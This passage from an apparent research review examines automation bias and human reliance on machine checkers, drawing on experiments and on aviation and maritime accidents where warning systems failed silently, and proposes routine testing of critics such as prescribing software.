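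The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those on which the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. The share would be higher if it counted only the cases in which the AI could have misled an expert. Some of the 38 changes would have happened without AI, because experts are inconsistent, as the readers in the UK mammography trial were. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that made both sets of estimates without AI, so they can't say how many of the changes the AI caused.

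In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, the experts' own earlier estimates had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. The AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure. More experienced experts gave the AI less weight. These weights describe the influence of seeing the AI's estimate before deciding, because the experts saw it while forming their final estimates. They had made their earlier estimates two weeks before, so they were not revising a committed answer as a critic's user does.

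The AI gave an estimate for every image, so this experiment also measured the effect of wrong advice, not silence. Taib's mammography readers likewise worked alone first and with AI some weeks later. Their cases included cancers that the AI had missed, and they found far fewer of these with AI than alone. Both experiments used a fixed order, so neither can show whether the experts would have done better by committing to an answer and then seeing the AI's output in the same sitting.

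Romeo and Conti (2025) review 35 experimental studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*. They conclude that explanations often fail to stop people from following bad advice, and that putting more effort into verification makes people less complacent about wrong recommendations. They suggest designs that encourage people to verify the advice themselves. The same effort may achieve less when the critic is silent, because silence gives people nothing in particular to verify.

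### Working before, after or alongside another checker

None of the experiments on order reports whether people who expected a check gave worse first answers than people who expected none, so they can't show whether people try less hard when they expect a check. Research on social loafing comes closer, but its relevance depends on whether the partner in each study works before the person, after the person or at the same time.

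*Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which people monitored an automated process, either alone or in teams. Team members who didn't expect feedback on their own performance cross-checked the automation significantly less than people working alone and found 25% fewer of its failures. Their combined results as a team were no better than those of one person working alone. When team members expected individual feedback, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and teams did better than individuals.

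The combined teams did worse than loafing alone would predict if partners' misses were unrelated. Suppose a person working alone finds 80% of the failures and each member of a pair finds 25% fewer, or 60%. The pair would then find 84% between them. With the same 25% drop, a pair would do worse than one person only if that person found more than 89% alone. So people working alone may have found nearly all the failures, or partners may have tended to miss the same ones.

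Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues on theoretical grounds that a system with more redundancy can be less reliable because people leave the work to others. With a machine critic, only the doctor can slack off, because the critic's hit rate doesn't fall when the doctor relaxes. A good critic is therefore less likely than a second person to make the system less reliable.

Susan Pinker's *Does Working With Robots Make Humans Slack Off?* describes a later experiment by Helene Cymek and her colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin, in which 44 volunteers inspected electronic components for faults such as bad welds. Some worked alone, and others double-checked components that a robot had already inspected. According to Pinker, people treated robots as they treat human partners, and Cymek had previously found that people reduce their effort when working with a human partner.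 Robohub's *do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* adds that the volunteers saw the robot's work but did not work with it directly, and that people who know they are being watched may loaf less than they would in a factory. The researchers expect a much greater loss of motivation on long, routine shifts with little feedback.

The volunteers could see what the robot had already done, as a pilot sees the computer's route, and they were the last to check. This is not direct evidence about a doctor who writes an order before the software looks at it, although the doctor and the volunteers may both reason that somebody else is checking the same work.

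Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, explicitly studied position in a routine error-checking task. They reject the engineering assumption that each added back-up brings a proportional gain in safety. They argue that a person's motivation depends on how reliable and accurate the other parts of the system seem. If so, a doctor who thinks highly of the software should make less effort before committing to a decision than one who distrusts it. Clinicians' remarks about relying on prescribing software and poor spellers' remarks about their spelling checkers fit this. But Lyell's students made fewer transcription mistakes with the software than without it, which points the other way.

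The effect of individual feedback suggests one reason a critic might cause less loafing than a partner who inspects first. Each correct warning shows the doctor a fault in their own order, so a doctor who becomes careless will see more warnings and may notice. But the feedback covers only the faults the critic can detect. If the software checks pairs of drugs but not doses, a doctor who becomes careless about doses will see no increase in warnings.

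The hospital could give broader feedback by having a pharmacist check a sample of the orders that drew no alert and report the results to each doctor. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, expecting such feedback brought people's checking back to the level of those working alone. Nobody in that experiment was checking their own work or using a critic, so the effect on prescribing is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

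| Point at which the person slackens | Predicted effect of deciding first | Evidence found | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before committing, because a check will follow | No protection, and possibly harm | People monitoring together found 25% fewer failures than people alone, unless they expected individual feedback (*Redundant Automation Monitoring*). Poor spellers said that they tried less hard, but prescribing students made fewer uncaught mistakes with software. | Weak and mixed. The monitoring partners worked side by side, and the robot inspected before the person. |
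| After silence, by not looking again | Protection, if the first search was thorough | Radiologists overlooked 27% of the clear-cut findings that the AI missed when they saw its output early, and 25% when they decided first (Fogliato and colleagues). | Weak. There were few missed findings, and a difference of 15 points either way is possible. |
| In revision, by withdrawing a correct finding | Harm, because there is a finding to withdraw, offset by reluctance to change a decision | Radiologists withdrew 18 of about 770 findings that the AI had not flagged (Fogliato and colleagues). Some mammogram readers treated the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a patient. | Moderate that withdrawals were rare among these eight radiologists. Unknown how many were mistakes. |

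## Accidents in which a warning system stayed silent

In most of the experiments so far, the machine was running but missed a fault. Accident investigators have also documented cases in which the critic was off and its users had no sign of it. The clearest cases come from airliners. Before take-off, pilots extend the flaps and slats, movable surfaces on the back and front edges of the wings that let an aircraft fly at low speed. An aircraft that takes off without extending them may stall, which means its wings stop producing enough lift. Many airliners therefore have a take-off configuration warning, which sounds if the pilots apply take-off power before setting the aircraft up correctly.

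This warning is a critic of the pilots' preparation. On the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, or MD-82, the type in the first two accidents below, it compares the position of the flap handle with the setting the pilots have entered into a cockpit computer, and checks the slats and other items. If it finds a fault, a horn sounds and a synthetic voice names the item, for example "flaps". The pilots hear nothing if it finds no fault or if it has no power.

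### Northwest 255, Detroit, 1987

Northwest Airlines flight 255 crashed seconds after taking off from Detroit on 16 August 1987, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1988) concludes that the pilots never extended the flaps or slats, and that the takeoff warning did not sound.

The first officer was supposed to extend the flaps soon after the aircraft began to taxi, without having to tell the captain. That evening he first had to copy down a new airport bulletin and then look up whether the aircraft was light enough for the shorter runway that controllers had assigned. The captain missed a turn. Neither pilot called for the taxi checklist, whose first item required both to check the flaps and say the setting aloud. Eight months earlier, the airline had removed a second flap check from the list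 that pilots run just before take-off. The NTSB thinks the pilots believed they had finished the taxi checklist because, by the time the interruptions ended, the aircraft had reached a point where they would normally have done so.

Investigators used the sound of the stall warning to work out why the take-off warning was silent. The aircraft's two stall voices normally sound slightly out of step and produce an echo, but the cockpit recording contained only one. The missing voice and the take-off warning shared a power supply, which must therefore have been dead. The NTSB traced the loss of power to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat, but could not tell whether someone had pulled the breaker, it had tripped, or it had stopped conducting while looking closed. The pilots had spent about two seconds checking the circuit breakers before departure.

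The cockpit also had a light to show that the warning unit had failed. The unit's self-test did not count a loss of incoming power as a failure, so the light stayed dark. The manufacturer had installed the light mainly to help mechanics. The manufacturer's safety analysis, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved, wrongly stated that the light would come on if the unit lost power. A Northwest training manager testified that pilots learned about the light and would expect it to come on if the unit failed. They could easily take a dark light to mean that the warning was working.

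An FAA engineer testified that the agency would have approved the analysis even if it had been correct, because pilots had other ways to check the flaps. The FAA therefore treated the warning system as dispensable, since people act first. That reasoning is sound only if pilots check as carefully with a warning system as they would without one.

### Whether the Detroit pilots relied on the warning

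The NTSB found "no indication" that the pilots failed to set the flaps because they were relying on the warning. This is weak evidence either way. Both pilots had died, and the recording was unlikely to reveal such reliance because people seldom say aloud that they are leaving a check to a machine. The NTSB's explanation, habit combined with distraction, would apply equally to an aircraft with no warning system.

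Other Northwest pilots did treat silence as confirmation. Some testified that they would briefly advance a throttle during taxi and, if no warning sounded, assume the aircraft was ready. They did this to catch slightly wrong trim settings, which otherwise set off the warning on the runway and forced them to abandon the take-off. One of the airline's check pilots recommended the practice. But the warning would also stay silent if it had failed, and the NTSB worried that pilots would think they were testing the warning itself.

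A professor from the University of Miami described a similar habit to the inquiry, which he called "primary backup inversion". Pilots are supposed to announce when they are 1,000 feet from their assigned altitude, and an automatic alert sounds at 700 feet as a backup. In practice, he said, a pilot will wait for the alert and then say "a thousand to go", so the backup comes first. This testimony is the closest the inquiry came to evidence that people take less care before a machine checks their work, but it concerns a different device and other crews.

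The NTSB was more definite about the effect of the silence after takeoff. When the stall alarm began as the aircraft left the ground, the pilots had every reason to think the flaps were out, and the missing warning "would have further reinforced their belief". Controllers had been warning of windshear, a sudden change in wind, and the pilots probably thought they had flown into it. The windshear procedure does not involve changing the flaps. The aircraft was in the air for only 14 seconds, so the pilots may not have had time to work out the real cause even if the missing warning had not misled them.

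### Spanair 5022, Madrid, 2008

Twenty-one years later, another MD-82 took off from Madrid with its flaps and slats retracted and no warning, and 154 of the 172 people on board died. Spain's accident commission, CIAIAC, reported in *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP* (2011) that the crew had set the flaps correctly an hour earlier, when they first taxied out. They returned to the stand because a probe that measures air temperature read far too high. Technicians found that the probe's heater was on when it should have been off. They disconnected the heater, as the rules allowed when no ice was forecast, and the crew began their preparations again.

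The second time, the crew had several chances to notice the flaps:

- After starting the engines, they should have moved the flap lever and checked it against the indicator lights. At that point in the checklist, the captain asked the first officer to request permission to taxi, and they skipped the item.
- During taxi, they should have covered the flaps in the take-off briefing, but they omitted this too. They were also talking to a colleague who was riding in the cockpit.
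- Just before take-off, the first officer read out a series of final values: "eight, eleven, aligned, eleven, stowed". The flaps had been at 11° on the first taxi and were now at 0°.

CIAIAC concluded that nobody verified the actual position on the instruments during this last check. The recording is consistent with the first officer reciting the values from memory, or with him glancing at the indicator and seeing what he expected, like the students in Manzey's spacecraft simulation who opened the right readings without taking them in.

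The take-off warning may have failed for the same reason that the probe overheated. A relay tells the aircraft's systems whether it is on the ground, and cuts off the take-off warning in flight. If the relay had stuck in its flight position, it could have kept both the heater on and the warning off. CIAIAC had the relay analysed three times and also considered other faults, but could not reliably establish the cause. If the relay was the cause, the hot probe was the only visible sign that the warning system was off, and the repair removed that sign without fixing the relay.

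CIAIAC lists the absent warning and poor coordination between the pilots as contributing factors, but does not name reliance on the warning among the causes. Colleagues described the captain as meticulous and as someone who "asked for flaps", which suggests an interrupted habit more than a routine of leaving the check to the machine. COPAC, the Spanish pilots' professional body, argued in *Revisión Independiente Informe CIAIAC A-032/2008* (2012) that parts of the CIAIAC report lead readers to misinterpret its conclusions.

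### A conflict alert that was off during the Überlingen collision

A short-term conflict alert acts as a critic of how an air traffic controller has arranged the traffic, warning the controller when two aircraft are about to pass too close to each other. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo aircraft under the control of the Zurich centre collided near Überlingen in Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), gives the death toll as 71.

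The centre's radar was running in a fallback mode that night. According to Aviation Safety Network, the visual conflict alert did not appear on the controllers' screens in this mode. One controller had gone to rest, leaving the other to cover two workstations with separate radio frequencies. RVS's *Tu154M and B757, midair collision, near Überlingen, Lake Constance, Germany, July 2002* adds that controllers at the German centre in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft converging but could not pass the warning on.

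How far the missing alert could have misled the Zurich controller depends on whether he knew it was off. If he did not, he could have taken the lack of an alert to mean that there was no conflict. If he did, he had a reason to look harder himself, but he might not have had the time. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that he was doing work that needed at least two people, and that BFU criticised his employer, Skyguide, rather than him. Unlike the dead circuit breaker at Detroit, the fallback mode was an outage that the centre had planned for, since it had increased the minimum distance between aircraft from five to seven nautical miles. The centre could therefore have told its controllers that the alert was off.

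### The Royal Majesty, where the machine did the navigating

The NTSB blamed over-reliance on automation for an accident at sea, though the machine's role there was different. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket while sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), it was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt.

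The cable to the ship's GPS antenna came loose less than an hour after departure (NTSB, 1997). The receiver then switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from speed and heading. The autopilot could not detect the switch, so it went on steering without correcting for wind and current.

According to the NTSB (1998), the autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and was meant to sound a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. But the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, so both positions left out the same wind and current, which probably explains why they continued to agree. This is an extreme case of the overlap that Strigini and colleagues expressed as covariance, because the check could not detect the error it was meant to catch. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which uses radio signals from land. The NTSB (1997)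 concluded that a comparison with Loran-C could have revealed the error, but the autopilot had no way to make one.

A separate shallow-water alarm was effectively off. According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, the crew had left it at zero when they sailed and should have reset it to three metres, a setting that would have triggered it over two earlier shoals.

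The officers' task was to monitor a machine that did the navigating, much as Skitka's students monitored gauges with an automated aid. They had no course of their own for the machine to check. The accident therefore supports the concern about people who supervise automation, but it offers little evidence about pilots who set the flaps themselves and have a warning system as a backup.

### What accident reports can establish

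Accident investigations can establish in detail that a warning system stayed silent during a fault. In the Spanair case, the voice and data recordings together showed that a pilot read out "eleven" with the flaps at zero. Investigations can also show how a warning system came to be off with no sign to the crew, which none of the experiments tested. After the Detroit crash, investigators opened the same circuit breaker on a similar aircraft and found that the fail light stayed dark.

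Accidents can't show what the same pilots would have done in an aircraft with no warning system. Pilots who forget to set the flaps hear a horn and stop if the warning works, and may still notice in time if it doesn't. Nearly every crash with unset flaps will therefore also involve a silent warning, even if no pilot has ever relied on one. Because simple forgetting would produce this pattern, it isn't evidence of reliance.

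A better test would be to compare how often crews reach the runway with the flaps unset in aircraft with and without a warning system. Alarms could give the rate for aircraft with one, since each justified alarm marks a forgotten item, but airlines would have to separate these alarms from the ones caused by slightly wrong trim settings. Pilots' own incident reports, some of which CIAIAC reviewed, can show that crews sometimes forget, but not how often, because pilots choose what to report.

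### Testing the critic before relying on it

At the time of the Detroit accident, Northwest required crews to test the warning mainly when they took over an aircraft or after an overnight stop. Sixteen days after the crash, the manufacturer recommended that pilots test it before leaving the gate on every flight. By May 1988, according to the NTSB, every airline that flew the type had adopted the change.

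The test works because it uses a known fault. With the flaps still up at the gate, advancing the throttles should set off the horn and the voice, so silence means the warning has failed. Some Northwest pilots checked the throttles during taxi, after they had set the flaps, when silence was expected whether or not the warning worked.

The remedy had apparently weakened by 2008. Euroresidentes' *Spanair did not apply routine safety checks on warning systems*, a news account of CIAIAC's preliminary report, says that the manufacturer wanted the test at the start of the day and at every stopover, but Spanair asked for it only once a day or when both pilots changed. The crew had already flown from Barcelona that morning, so Spanair's rule did not require them to repeat it in Madrid. *Una comprobación recomendada por Boeing pudo evitar el accidente del MD-82* (Otero, *El País*, 2008) reported that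 the recommended check could have prevented the accident. That is plausible if the relay was at fault, because the probe was already overheating on the first taxi. After the accident, the European regulator issued an airworthiness directive, the FAA issued a safety alert, and Spanair changed its operations manual.

A test at the gate might not have saved flight 255. The warning had worked after a landing about two hours earlier, when a passenger in the cockpit heard the voice say "flaps, flaps", and the breaker could have failed at any time after that, including during the final taxi. The NTSB pointed out that a test does not reveal later failures. In a letter to the FAA, *Safety Recommendation* (1988), it therefore also asked for the fail light to come on whenever the unit lost power, so that pilots would not need a test to discover the loss.

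A hospital could test its prescribing software by entering a known dangerous pair of drugs for a fictitious patient. If no warning appears, staff know that the link to the database is down or that someone has switched off the alerts. If failures happen at random times, doctors work without the critic for an average of half the interval between tests, which is 12 hours with a daily test and 30 minutes with an hourly one. The software could run the test itself and announce a failure, as long as the announcement doesn't depend on the part that has failed.

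Such a test only shows whether the critic is running. Software that never checks doses or doesn't recognise a trade name would still pass every hour, and doctors who know it passed might trust its silence about doses a little more.
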